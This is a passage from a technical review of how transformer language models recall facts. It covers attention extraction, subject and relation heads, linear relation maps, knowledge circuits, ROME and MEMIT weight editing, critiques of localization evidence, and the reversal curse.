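Knockout shows that information about the subject reaches "in", but that information could be the requested city or just the subject's name. To find out which, Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding to what each attention layer adds at the last position. They counted an extraction event when the top token matched the model's final prediction. In GPT-2 XL, 68.2% of the queries had at least one such event in an attention layer, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers at the same position. The rates in GPT-J were 76.7% and 41%.

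Extraction by attention depended on both the subject and the rest of the prompt. In GPT-2 XL, the extraction rate fell to 30.2% when attention had no access to the subject's tokens and to 31.5% when it had no access to the other tokens. The rate was 44.4% when attention had access only to the last subject token and the last position.

The attention layers also do more than copy the most prominent word from the subject. When the researchers read the subject's vector with the logit lens at the layer of an extraction event, the right attribute ranked about 1,000th on average. It ranked first in the attention layer's output, as the definition of an extraction event requires. A few very poor ranks can dominate such an average, so the typical jump may be smaller.

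Some heads seem to store associations in their own weights. A head's matrix W determines what it writes for a given input, so Geva and colleagues gave the matrix the raw embedding of each token in the subject's name and looked at the ten tokens whose scores it raised most. For 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one head had the right attribute among its ten. For example, one head in layer 37 of GPT-2 XL maps "iPod" to "Apple". The pairs were spread over 150 heads, and a few of these encode hundreds of pairs each.

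This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that attention weights can store facts, but some of the pairs are only rules of thumb about names. One head maps "van" to "Amsterdam", which is the right answer for the Dutch theologian Philippus van Limborch but would be given for many other people too. The test showed no such pair in most extraction events, which is expected if the head needs an enriched subject vector, because the test used the bare tokens.

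Attention produced no extraction event for 31.8% of the queries in GPT-2 XL, although the model answered all of them correctly. MLP layers account for some of these. Geva and colleagues report that in 10.2% of cases an MLP layer extracted the attribute and no attention layer did. It is unclear whether this is a share of all queries, which would leave about 22% with no extraction event of either kind, or only of those with an MLP extraction, which would leave about 29%. The researchers don't explain these remaining cases. Perhaps several layers each raise the answer's score without any of them ranking it first.

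### Contributions that add up to the answer

Chughtai and colleagues found this pattern in Pythia 2.8B, using 106 prompts about ten relations. The prompts about landmarks ended in unambiguous phrases such as "is in the city of" or "is in the country of".

Their method extends direct logit attribution. A head's output is a weighted sum over positions, so its contribution to a logit splits into a part from the subject's tokens and a part from the relation's tokens. They call a head a subject head if the subject part is on average more than ten times the relation part, a relation head if the reverse is true, and a mixed head otherwise. They say the boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

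Subject heads raise the scores of the subject's attributes, whether or not they answer the prompt. For the Eiffel Tower, one subject head in layer 17 raises "Paris", "France" and even "London". Relation heads raise many possible answers to the question, largely regardless of the subject. In "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the most important relation head ranks "England" and "Netherlands" above "France". MLP layers at the last position act much like relation heads, raising a whole category of answers without raising the right one more than the others.

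Mixed heads use information from both the subject and the relation. One in layer 23 adds 1.23 to the logit of "French" and 1.18 to that of "France" from the Eiffel Tower's tokens. From the relation's tokens, it adds about 0.31 to "French" and 0.42 to "France". The subject's tokens alone would raise "French" more, but the head's total contribution is 1.59 for "France" and 1.53 for "French".

The same can happen across components. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four components add these amounts to the logits after "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of":

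| Component (invented example) | Paris | France | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject head | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| Relation head | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| Mixed head | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| MLP layers | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Sum | 6.1 | 4.7 | 3.8 |

The subject head and the mixed head favour "France", while the relation head and the MLP layers favour "London". But "Paris" has the highest total because it is the only candidate that gets substantial support from all four. It leads "France" by 1.4 and "London" by 2.3, which makes it about four times as probable as "France" and ten times as probable as "London". None of the four components would count as extracting the answer under the extraction-event measure, because none of them favours "Paris".

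The model's wrong predictions support this account. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the model ranks "France" first, "Belgium" second and "Paris" third. "Belgium" fits the relation and "Paris" fits the subject, as one would expect if the model added together two separate sets of candidates.

Averaged over the dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. These figures exclude several components that lowered the logit. The mix varied with the relation. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the subject heads' direct contribution to the logits, the model's loss rose by 250% for the countries of landmarks but by only 17% for athletes' sports. Removing the relation heads' direct contribution raised the loss by 710% for landmarks and 254% for athletes.

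### Does the relation select the attribute?

Subject heads also extract attributes that are irrelevant to the relation. After "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still significantly raises the score of "basketball". "Basketball" scores below the countries only because other components raise the countries' scores.

This conflicts with the third step of the standard account, in which the last position uses the relation to pick out the matching attribute. A head can do this through its query, which depends on what the last position already contains. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of heads that work this way, all related to countries. One attends more strongly to the subject when the prompt calls for a country or a city. They judged the mechanism relatively unimportant in their examples.

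Either mechanism could explain the drop in extraction from 68.2% to 31.5%. Blocking the relation's tokens would stop a query from selecting the attribute, but it would also remove what relation heads add to the same layer's output, and either loss could push the right answer out of first place. The early arrival of the relation is better evidence for selection, because the order wouldn't matter if the contributions were only added together. The two mechanisms can also coexist, and the heads that respond to requests for countries suggest that they do.

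In the larger Pythia 6.9B, the heads' roles are less distinct. Relation heads there often raise the correct attribute even though they attend only to the relation's tokens. After "plays the sport of", one head in layer 26 raises "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. Chughtai and colleagues suspected that earlier heads had already copied facts about the athlete to the word "sport". When they blocked attention from the relation's tokens to the subject's, the head raised the same set of sports for every athlete.

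So the detour that limits attention knockout does occur, at least in Pythia 2.8B. A head's label therefore describes where the head reads, but the information it delivers may have come from a different token. The researchers expect larger models to have more sophisticated circuits.

### A linear map from subject to attribute

Another approach is to leave the heads aside and describe their combined effect. Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether one simple formula can replace everything between the subject's vector and the answer. Let s be the vector at the last subject token after some middle layer, and F(s) the last-layer vector from which the model predicts the attribute. For a given relation, they propose

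F(s) ≈ β W s + b

where W is a matrix, b is a vector and β is a single number. All subjects share the same W and b, so one formula would take Miles Davis to the trumpet and Cat Stevens to the guitar.

The researchers calculate W from the model itself instead of training it. They run a prompt such as "Miles Davis plays the" and measure how much each entry of F(s) changes for a tiny change in each entry of s. The table of these slopes, called the Jacobian, is W for that subject s₀. The offset that makes the formula exact at this point is

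b = F(s₀) − W s₀

Hernandez and colleagues then average W and b over eight subjects. The resulting slopes are too small, by a factor of about 2.5 for athletes' sports and 4.2 for capital cities. They attribute this to layer normalization, which discards the length of a vector, and correct for it with one value of β per model, 2.25 for GPT-J.

The test covered 47 relations and used only examples that the model completed correctly. For 48% of the relations, the formula predicted the same first token as the model for a majority of new subjects. It worked much less well when applied to the subject's raw embedding, so it depends on subject enrichment. When the prompt contained only the subject, the formula worked about as well as it did with the full prompt, so the attribute was already decodable before the model had received any question.

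The linear methods did worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. For the chief executives of companies, no linear method matched GPT-J's answer more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J named 69 of the executives correctly. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible names for one layer to encode linearly. In such cases, GPT-J must use a more complicated computation that the formula does not capture.

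The researchers also inverted the map to test whether the model uses the directions in W, which successful predictions alone do not show. They calculated which edit to the vector for Miles Davis should change the answer from "trumpet" to "guitar". When they made that edit, GPT-J answered "guitar". On average over the relations, such edits succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 59% for the formula's ordinary predictions. This comparison favours the edits, because the researchers chose the layer and one other setting for each relation to maximise the edits' success. Still, the edits worked almost as well as replacing the whole vector with that of a subject that has the new attribute.

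For sports, the map worked from layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J and then abruptly failed. This failure disappeared when the answer directly followed the athlete's name, without "plays the sport of" in between. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that later layers overwrite the attributes at the subject's last token to predict the next word, which in the usual prompt is "plays".

The formula fits the evidence about attention heads, because a head with fixed attention weights is a linear map from the vector it reads to the vector it writes. The two terms also loosely match the additive account, because βWs depends on the subject, while b is the same for every subject, like the list of countries whose scores a relation head raises. But the formula summarises all paths through the network, including those through late MLP layers, so its success doesn't show which components produce the attribute.

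### When a late MLP layer turns France into Paris

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, give late MLP layers a larger role. They tested 15 wordings of the prompt "The capital of France is" with 15 countries, mainly on the 12-layer GPT-2 small. In their account, attention passes the country's name forward, and an MLP layer at the last position applies something like a function get_capital(X).

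The logit lens shows the two stages. In layer 9 (counting from 0), a head attends to "France", and the country's name becomes prominent at the last position. "France" still leads after layer 10's attention heads add their output, and "Paris" leads for the first time after that layer's MLP.

Yet the output of that MLP layer, read on its own, favours neither word. It is almost at right angles to both of their directions in the unembedding. To explain how it can still change the ranking, Lv and colleagues approximated it as a weighted sum:

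MLP output ≈ b + weighted outputs of the layer's attention heads + weighted incoming vector

The weights and the vector b come from fitting this formula to the model's activations on the prompts. Within the plane defined by the "France" and "Paris" directions, b points approximately from the country towards the capital, with a cosine similarity of 0.946. Adding b to the residual stream therefore lowers the country's component relative to the capital's.

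This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a plane has only two dimensions. For a single pair of words, about one random vector in ten would point at least that closely in the right direction. Also, b is the same vector for every country, so it can raise capitals relative to countries, but it can't encode that France goes with Paris and Japan with Tokyo.

That knowledge has to come from the rest of the sum or from elsewhere in the network, and Lv and colleagues found one source. The head in layer 9 that passes on the country's name also raises some correct capitals, even when its input is just the country's embedding, which they call partial function application. If the head supplies candidates for the right capital and the MLP layer then raises capitals in general, the result is much like what the additive account describes. Subtracting b in layer 10 and checking whether the model still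 prefers "Paris" would test the MLP layer's part more directly.

In the last layer, the probability of the correct answer falls again. Lv and colleagues attribute this to two processes in GPT-2 small. Most attention heads in that layer read the first position and copy common tokens such as "and" or "a" from it to the last position. The MLP layer then moves the vector towards a frequency-weighted average of all tokens. When they blocked the first process and subtracted the last layer's b to counter the second, the average probability of the right capital rose from 5.53% to 25.93%. McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLP layers reduce the logit of the leading token.

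The proposed explanation is that training penalises confident wrong answers severely, so slightly lowering the probability of every confident answer reduces the total penalty. This is plausible but untested, and the evidence about the average token comes only from the GPT-2 family. In the last layer of Llama-2-7B, the attention heads supported the right answer and only the MLP layer suppressed it. That model gave the correct capital a final probability of 29%, while its chat version, which was trained further on dialogue and human preferences, gave it 77%.

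### Word order, model or method

In all of these accounts, attention carries information from the subject to the last position. They differ on whether that information is already the attribute or still mostly the subject's name.

Word order explains little of the disagreement. It could matter because in "The capital of France is", unlike in the Eiffel Tower prompt, the relation comes before the subject, so the vector at "France" can already contain the fact that the sentence is about a capital. But Lv and colleagues repeated their experiment with "France's capital is" and found the same important heads and the same sequence of layers, with a cosine similarity of 0.944. The main change was that the country's probability in layer 9 fell from about 50% to 5%, because the model now gave "located" a higher probability. Geva and colleagues also split their prompts by word order, and information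 about the subject reached the last position in the same range of layers in both groups.

The choice of model explains more, but not everything. GPT-2 small has a quarter of the layers of GPT-2 XL, but Lv and colleagues found similar stages in Llama-2-7B, which is about as large as GPT-J. OPT-1.3B, an open model from Meta, was an exception. For the capital of England, its MLP layer moved the prediction from "England" towards "not" (cosine similarity 0.778) rather than "London" (0.1). Late MLP layers can evidently do different things in different models, and Lv and colleagues say each case needs its own analysis.

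Method and choice of facts probably matter most. An extraction event requires the attribute to be the top token in what an attention layer adds. If a head writes "France" strongly and "Paris" a little less strongly, no extraction is counted, and a researcher looking at the top token would say that the head passes on the country. If "Paris" were slightly stronger than "France", the same head would count as extracting the capital.

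It is also unusually easy to see a head passing on a name when the name is a country's. The logit lens can show "France" because it is one token, but no single token stands for the Eiffel Tower, so the lens might show nothing recognisable if a head passed on the monument's identity. Applying both measures to the same model and prompts would show how much of the disagreement is real.

### Knowledge circuits as a check

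The studies above mostly examine one type of component at a time. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, instead looked for the whole set of connections that a model needs to recall a type of fact. They treated GPT-2 medium as a graph whose nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLP layers and the output. For every connection e, they set what it carries to zero and calculated

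score(e) = log P(answer) − log P(answer without e)

If the score was below a threshold, they removed the connection permanently and moved on to the next. The remaining connections formed the knowledge circuit. They then ran this circuit alone and checked whether the right answer was among its top ten tokens.

On average, circuits with less than 10% of the connections ranked the right answer in the top ten for 73% of the facts used to find them, compared with 98% for the full model. Random circuits of the same size scored zero on the test facts. The non-random circuits contained heads that move information from the subject to the last token, heads that read the relation, heads that do both, and MLP layers. This supports the view that recall needs several kinds of component, but it doesn't show whether attention or an MLP layer produces the capital.

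The averages hide large differences between relations:

| Relation | Full model, new facts | Circuit alone, new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Country of a landmark | 16% | 36% |
| Language of a country | 16% | 75% |
| Capital of a country | 0% | 0% |
| Colour inside a fruit | 93% | 13% |

Yao and colleagues suggest that the circuit sometimes does better than the full model because it is free of noise from other components. But the circuit could also score well on this measure without recalling anything about the landmark. If it made the most common countries more likely after any landmark, as a relation head does, the right one would often be in its top ten. Comparing the circuit's top answers for different landmarks would show whether this is happening.

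*How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025), a later study of how such circuits change during training, holds that a knowledge circuit should reproduce the full model's performance on its own. The circuit for fruit colours clearly fails that standard. Even the circuit for a landmark's country, the relation closest to the Eiffel Tower prompt, reproduced only 60% of the answers it was built from.

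## Rewriting a stored fact, and what a successful edit shows

Meng and colleagues tested their localization hypothesis by changing the model's weights. If an MLP layer in the middle of the network stores the Eiffel Tower's location, then editing that layer should make the model place the tower in Rome however the prompt is worded, while still placing the Louvre in Paris. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes only the matrix W₂ of a single MLP layer.

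### Choosing the key and the value

If W₂ is treated as a linear associative memory, changing the Eiffel Tower's stored location to Rome requires a key k* that represents the tower and a value v* that makes the model continue with "Rome".

The key is the list of neuron activations at "Tower" in the chosen layer. These vary a little with the text before the name, so Meng and colleagues let the model generate 50 random texts of 2 to 10 tokens, put each one in front of the name and average the activations:

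k* = average over texts j of σ(W₁ · x(text j + "The Eiffel Tower"))

Finding the value takes a search, because nobody knows in advance which vector means "is in Rome" at that layer. An optimiser replaces the layer's output at "Tower" with a trial vector z, runs the rest of the network, and adjusts z step by step to reduce this loss:

loss(z) = average over texts j of −log P(Rome | text j + prompt, z) + KL divergence

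The first term falls as "Rome" becomes more probable. The KL divergence measures how far z shifts the model's predictions after "The Eiffel Tower is a", so it penalises vectors that would make the model describe the tower as a different kind of thing. The weights stay fixed during the search, and the best z becomes v*.

### The update, with numbers

ROME then changes the matrix in one step:

Ŵ = W + (v* − W k*) (C⁻¹ k*)ᵀ ÷ ((C⁻¹ k*)ᵀ k*)

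W is the old W₂ and Ŵ is the new one. The difference v* − W k* is the desired output for the tower minus the old output. C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys from ordinary text, so C shows which neurons tend to be active together. Meng and colleagues estimate it from a sample of Wikipedia. C⁻¹ is its inverse, and ᵀ turns a column into a row. The divisor is a number that scales the change so that Ŵ returns exactly v* for k*. The change is an outer product, which has rank one, hence the method's name. Ŵ changes the outputs for the keys in K less, in total squared change, than any other matrix that returns v* for the tower.

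The two-landmark memory can serve as an example. Its matrix is W = [[1, −0.75], [0, 1.25]]. The Eiffel Tower's key (1, 0) returns Paris, (1, 0), and the Colosseum's key (0.6, 0.8) returns Rome, (0, 1). The edit should make the tower return Rome, so k* = (1, 0) and v* = (0, 1). With the two landmarks as the only keys, the steps are:

C = [[1.36, 0.48], [0.48, 0.64]]

C⁻¹ k* = (1, −0.75), and the divisor is 1

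v* − W k* = (−1, 1)

change = [[−1, 0.75], [1, −0.75]]

Ŵ = [[0, 0], [1, 0.5]]

The tower now returns (0, 1). The Colosseum still returns (0, 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) = (0, 1), because its key is at right angles to C⁻¹ k*, even though that key overlaps with k*.

Without the covariance term (with C replaced by the identity matrix), the change would be [[−1, 0], [1, 0]] and the Colosseum's output would become (−0.6, 1.6). Its top answer would still be Rome, but only because the edit moves the tower to the Colosseum's city. Another Paris monument whose key overlaps with the tower's by 0.6 would go from (1, 0) to (0.4, 0.6), so its top answer would also become Rome.

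GPT-2 XL has far too many keys for such perfect protection, so ROME can only keep the total disturbance small. The example also exaggerates how completely an edit removes a fact. The first row of Ŵ is zero, so no key can return Paris any more, whereas in GPT-2 XL the edit changes only one of 48 MLP layers and the other 47 keep whatever they stored.

### Results on CounterFact

Meng and colleagues built a test set called CounterFact, with 21,919 records. Each contains a false statement to insert, two rewordings of the prompt, and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects, for which the old answer is true and should not change. If the edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the neighbours are other things in Paris. The model initially gives the false answers a low score.

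The first two columns below show how often the new answer was more probable than the old one. The last column shows how often the old answer remained more probable for neighbours. The figures come from 7,500 records.

| GPT-2 XL | Edited prompt | Rewordings | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with small weight changes only | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
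| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| MEND, a second network that predicts the weight changes | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning often changed the answers for neighbours as well as for the subject, and the restrained version often failed on rewordings. ROME handled rewordings well and lowered the score on neighbours by only 2.7 points. On 2,000 records with GPT-J, it scored 99.9% on the edited facts, 99.1% on rewordings and 78.9% on neighbours. Editing knowledge neurons had very little effect, which further weakens the claim that a handful of neurons holds each fact.

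The scores are lenient, because an edit counts as a success whenever the model gives "Rome" a higher probability than "Paris". The new answer's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompt but 62.7 on rewordings, so the edit is weaker when the wording differs from the sentence the optimiser used.

### MEMIT and later editors

ROME edits one fact at a time, and Meng and colleagues intended it as a tool for studying how models store facts. Its successor MEMIT spreads the change over several MLP layers and can insert many facts at once. AlphaEdit, from 2025, restricts each update to directions that should not affect existing knowledge. Other editing methods keep the original weights and either add a separate memory or put the new fact into the prompt.

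Researchers still regularly use MEMIT. In September 2026, Friedman and Song used it to edit layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The weaknesses they list for this family of methods include that edited models apply the new fact inconsistently in longer texts. Researchers often still use causal tracing to choose which layers to edit, as *Moir* (2026) does for MEMIT in versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1 and OLMo2.

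### From a working edit to a stored fact

Meng and colleagues ran ROME at many combinations of layer and token position in GPT-2 XL. The edits worked best at the last subject token and generalised best in the 18th layer, close to the peak of the causal traces. The team took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

That conclusion also assumes that an edit works less well in a layer that doesn't hold the fact, and that a successful edit replaces the old association instead of outweighing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five layers each raise the logit of "Paris" by 1 relative to "Rome". If an edit makes a sixth layer raise "Rome" by 7 relative to "Paris", the model answers "Rome" with a lead of 2. The edit succeeds even though the sixth layer never held the fact and the other five still hold it.

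Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the first premise on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact they measured the tracing effect of the MLP layers, in windows of five. They also edited the fact with ROME at nine different layers and scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the new answer:

rewrite score = (P after − P before) ÷ (1 − P before)

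If an edit works by replacing what a layer stores, it should work better on facts with a strong trace at that layer. At layer 6, the default for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so edits did slightly worse on facts with stronger traces. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. ROME and MEMIT edit layers 4 to 9 of this model, but many traces peaked elsewhere, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

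Hase and colleagues then used regression to predict the rewrite score. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer raised the explained variance by 0.1 percentage points, to 94.8%.

That result is partly a ceiling effect. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so most of the variance is the difference between the last layer and the others, which left little for tracing to explain. But the conclusion also held in settings where success varied more. They tried four other editing tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, with four editing methods. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 points. It added the most in a task designed to imitate causal tracing, in which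 the edit has to make the model give the right answer to a prompt with a noisy subject. Scores for rewordings and neighbours led to the same conclusion, as did tests on GPT-2 XL.

This is compatible with the sweep by Meng and colleagues, because they compared averages over many facts. Park and Jo made a similar comparison of layers in two diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream. In LLaDA, the layers with strong traces were also the best to edit, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits still worked in layers where the trace had faded. So tracing can indicate a good region to edit in a particular model, as *Moir* uses it, without showing which layer to edit for a particular fact.

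A different kind of search may do better. *Fisher-Driven Adaptive Locating for Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) selects layers by Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to small changes in its weights. Editors also work by changing weights, and selecting layers this way improved the results of several of them.

### Edits at random locations

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) gives an example, involving truthful answers rather than single facts, in which the evidence from edits looks strong at first but then disappears. An earlier method used classifiers to select 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, then added fixed vectors to their outputs, which made the model's answers more truthful. Wang and Veitch confirmed that the same procedure had much less effect at 16 random heads.

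The comparison was unfair to the random heads. The fixed vectors were computed from the same activations used to select the heads, so a head that the classifiers rated poorly also received a poor vector. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With these trained edits, 16 random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and both did about as well as an edit of all heads. They also tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five were just as effective, though the classifiers had rated none of the five highly.

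The same objection applies to ROME's value vector. The optimiser looks for any vector that makes the model output "Rome", so its success is weak evidence of what the layer wrote before the edit. But truthfulness is a broad behaviour, and changing the model's location for the Eiffel Tower without changing the Louvre's is a more demanding task. Meng and colleagues also made edits at other tokens, which serve as the kind of control that Wang and Veitch call for. Those edits generalised poorly or damaged other facts, which supports the choice of token more than the choice of layer.

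### Does an edit act on a necessary step?

Hase and colleagues think causal tracing shows where a forward pass carries information about a fact, while an edit shows where changing the weights can alter the answer, so they don't conclude that tracing is wrong. They suggest that edits succeed in so many layers because an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this puzzling, because swapping a transformer's layers usually does serious damage, so it should matter where information enters the residual stream.

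A defender of ROME can also make the weaker claim that the edit acts on a step that the recall has to pass through. The information that the MLP layers retrieve about the tower reaches "in" mainly through the vector at "Tower". All the layers below the attention heads write to that vector, which would explain why an edit succeeds in many of them. Hase and colleagues partly agree, since they accept that ROME does better on average at the last subject token than at other tokens.

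However, the evidence that this step is necessary comes from blocking attention. A successful edit shows that a new output at "Tower" is enough to produce "Rome", but the edit would also succeed if the model had a second route to "Paris" that the new output outweighed. ROME's success at late layers also weakens the defence. It still worked at layer 25 of GPT-J's 28, where an ordinary vector patched in at "Tower" should change very little. The edit probably works there because the optimiser can choose a much stronger vector than the model would produce itself.

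### Signs that the old answer survives

Benz and colleagues used the logit lens to compare the layers at which an original and an inserted answer appear. After "Elon Musk was born in", unedited GPT-2 XL continues with "South Africa". The first related token, "Cape", enters the top ten at layer 39, and "South" becomes the top token at layer 42. They then used ROME at layer 17 to change the birthplace to Germany. In the edited model, "Germany" was the top token from layer 24 onwards, 15 layers before "Cape" entered the top ten in the unedited model. If ROME had rewritten the model's original record of the birthplace, we would expect the new answer to appear at about the same depth as the old one.

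That is a single example, but Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found that edits were similarly too strong across 1,000 edits of the same model. GPT-2 XL gave the original answers an average probability of 0.045 and the inserted ones 0.87. The edited layer contributed 35 times as much to the answer's logit as before. The effect was much smaller in LLaMA-3.2.

Holmov and colleagues also tested whether the original answers were still in the edited model. They trained a mask, a fixed pattern that sets some weights of the edited matrix to zero, to make the model prefer the old answer again. The same mask had to work for 3,000 edits of different facts. On edits outside its training set, it made the model prefer the old answer to the new one in 68 to 82% of cases, depending on the model and on whether ROME or MEMIT had made the edit. It typically zeroed about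 a tenth of the matrix's weights or less. When the researchers kept the mask in place while ROME made new edits, the success rate of those edits fell from 98% to 38%.

The mask can't contain the answers to facts absent from its training, so the model must have kept them. This is strong evidence against the second premise, that an edit replaces the old association. It also fits the alternative retrieval paths that researchers have found in newer models. But the drop to 38% shows only that edits depend on the masked weights, not that the original recall does.

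Holmov and colleagues propose that edits succeed by "overattention", in which later attention layers respond disproportionately to the amplified signal and so suppress the old fact. They mainly measure how much the attention layers add to the answer's logit. That amount would also grow if the heads kept the same attention weights but copied a larger vector, so testing the proposal requires directly comparing the weights before and after the edit.

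Friedman and Song compared the features active in Gemma-2-2B before and after the Eiffel Tower edit. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a separately trained network that stands in for the MLP layers and splits their activity into features. New features appeared at the last subject token in layers 7 to 10, the layers MEMIT had edited, and at the last position in late layers. They included features for Roman antiquity, Romulus and Remus, and the papacy. The features that disappeared were mostly at the last position, in layers 15 to 25, and at the words "in the". One of these responds to text about the Louvre and another to the French Revolution.

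If the edit changed what the heads deliver, we would expect the losses at the last position whether or not "Paris" remained available at "Tower". One new feature at the subject, in layer 7, also appeared in 12 of the 25 edits that Friedman and Song compared, most of them about unrelated facts. They suspect that it reflects the act of writing a fact into the model rather than the particular fact, which agrees with the idea that different edits share a mechanism. The comparison is seriously limited because the transcoder learned its features from the unedited model and describes the edited one less well.

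### What an edit leaves unchanged

If the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome, it would also stand in Italy, and the nearest river would be the Tiber. Cohen and colleagues call such consequences ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2024). They found that ROME, MEMIT and other editors don't consistently produce them, and that stating the new fact in the prompt gave the best results. ROME also changes a fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that a statement that starts with the city and ends with the landmark needs a separate edit.

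An edit does affect some related outputs. After Meng and colleagues changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had worked with a fellow physician, Joseph Lister, and had invented the first vaccine, a claim the model made up. In the edited Gemma, one of the new features at the tower's name promotes "Italy". Physicians and vaccines are often mentioned with medicine, and Italy with Rome. A model can pick up such associations without working out what the new fact implies.

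Holmov and colleagues attribute the missing ripple effects to suppression, meaning that the old fact is still in the weights and the model can still use it to answer related questions. A simpler explanation is that the model may store the tower's city, its country and the nearest river as separate associations, so even a perfect replacement of the first would leave the other two unchanged. Failed ripple effects are therefore weak evidence that an edit has only hidden the old fact. The mask experiment is much better evidence, because it brings the old answer back.

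### When one edit breaks the model

A single ROME edit can also ruin a model's general ability to predict text, which is usually measured by perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. When Benz and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 XL complete "China is located on the continent of" with "Antarctica", the model's perplexity on ordinary text rose fifty-fold.

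The divisor in the update formula causes the collapse. Earlier work had found that it goes wrong when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt, as "China" is. Here both the divisor and the size of the weight change were about three orders of magnitude outside their normal range. Edits with the two-word subject "Sri Lanka" at the start of the prompt and with "Germany" in the middle did not harm the model, which supports this diagnosis. A corrected version of ROME removes the problem, so this kind of collapse comes from a flaw in the implementation and is not evidence about where the model stores facts.

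Milder damage is common in some models. Holmov and colleagues report that ROME edits raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 17.8 to an average of 44.5, but raised LLaMA-3.2's only from 9.46 to 9.59. After MEMIT inserted 1,000 facts into GPT-2 XL at once, the model's perplexity was 17.9. An editing method can therefore score well on CounterFact and still damage the model in ways that the three main scores don't measure.

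### Four meanings of localization

Much of the dispute about where facts are comes from using one word for several claims, each with its own test.

| Claim about a place in the network | Test | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The attribute is readable there | Apply a lens or a classifier to the vector | An athlete's sport is readable at the name by layer 6 of Pythia 2.8B |
| Activity there affects the answer | Patch or ablate activations | Middle MLP layers at the last subject token, in windows of several layers |
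| A change of weights there can alter the answer | Edit the weights | Every layer tested in GPT-J except the last |
| The model holds the fact there and nowhere else | Remove it there and look for other routes | Alternative paths and recovered answers count against this for many facts |

None of the first three claims implies the fourth. The third is the easiest to satisfy. Wang and Veitch call it tautological evidence, because a successful edit shows only that an edit at that place can succeed.

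Which claim matters depends on the purpose. Correcting an outdated answer requires only the third claim, along with checks on rewordings, neighbours and implied facts. Monitoring a behaviour by watching a few components requires something close to the fourth, because otherwise a change elsewhere in the network could alter the behaviour without showing up in those components.

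## Facts asked in reverse and facts chained in two steps

If MLP layers store facts as key-value pairs, with the subject as the key, two kinds of question should be harder than asking which city the Eiffel Tower is in. One names the city and asks for the tower. The other names the tower and asks for a fact about its city, such as which river flows through it.

A matrix that stores only the tower's location is the outer product W = v kᵀ, where k is the key for the tower and v is the value for Paris. If a prompt mentions Paris instead of the tower, the layer computes a different key, k′, and returns

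W k′ = (k · k′) v

This is at most a faint copy of the value for Paris. No key can make this matrix return the tower, so training has to create a separate entry for the reverse fact, with Paris as the key.

To name the river that runs through the Eiffel Tower's city, the network needs two lookups, one from the tower to Paris and one from Paris to the Seine. The second can't start until the first has produced a vector for Paris. Each layer runs only once at each position, so only the later layers are left for the second lookup. If the first lookup finishes at layer 15 and the link from Paris to the Seine is stored in layers 5 to 12, the model can answer each question separately but fail the combined one.

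### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested reversal with fictional celebrities, whom the models could not know from earlier training. One of them was Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For 30 facts, every training sentence put the name first, and for another 30 it put the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. A third group of facts appeared in both orders, to give the models a chance to learn that such facts are reversible. The researchers then asked about the first two groups in new wordings. The largest model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, gave these results:

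| Order in training | Asked in the same order | Asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is lower partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. The second row also shows that the key is whatever comes first in the training text, even if a knowledge base would list a different entity as the subject.

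The models had not learned the reversed facts even weakly. On average, 11 of the 12 fine-tuned models gave the correct name a slightly lower probability than a random name, though no difference was statistically significant. Larger models, a larger dataset and a question-and-answer format did not help.

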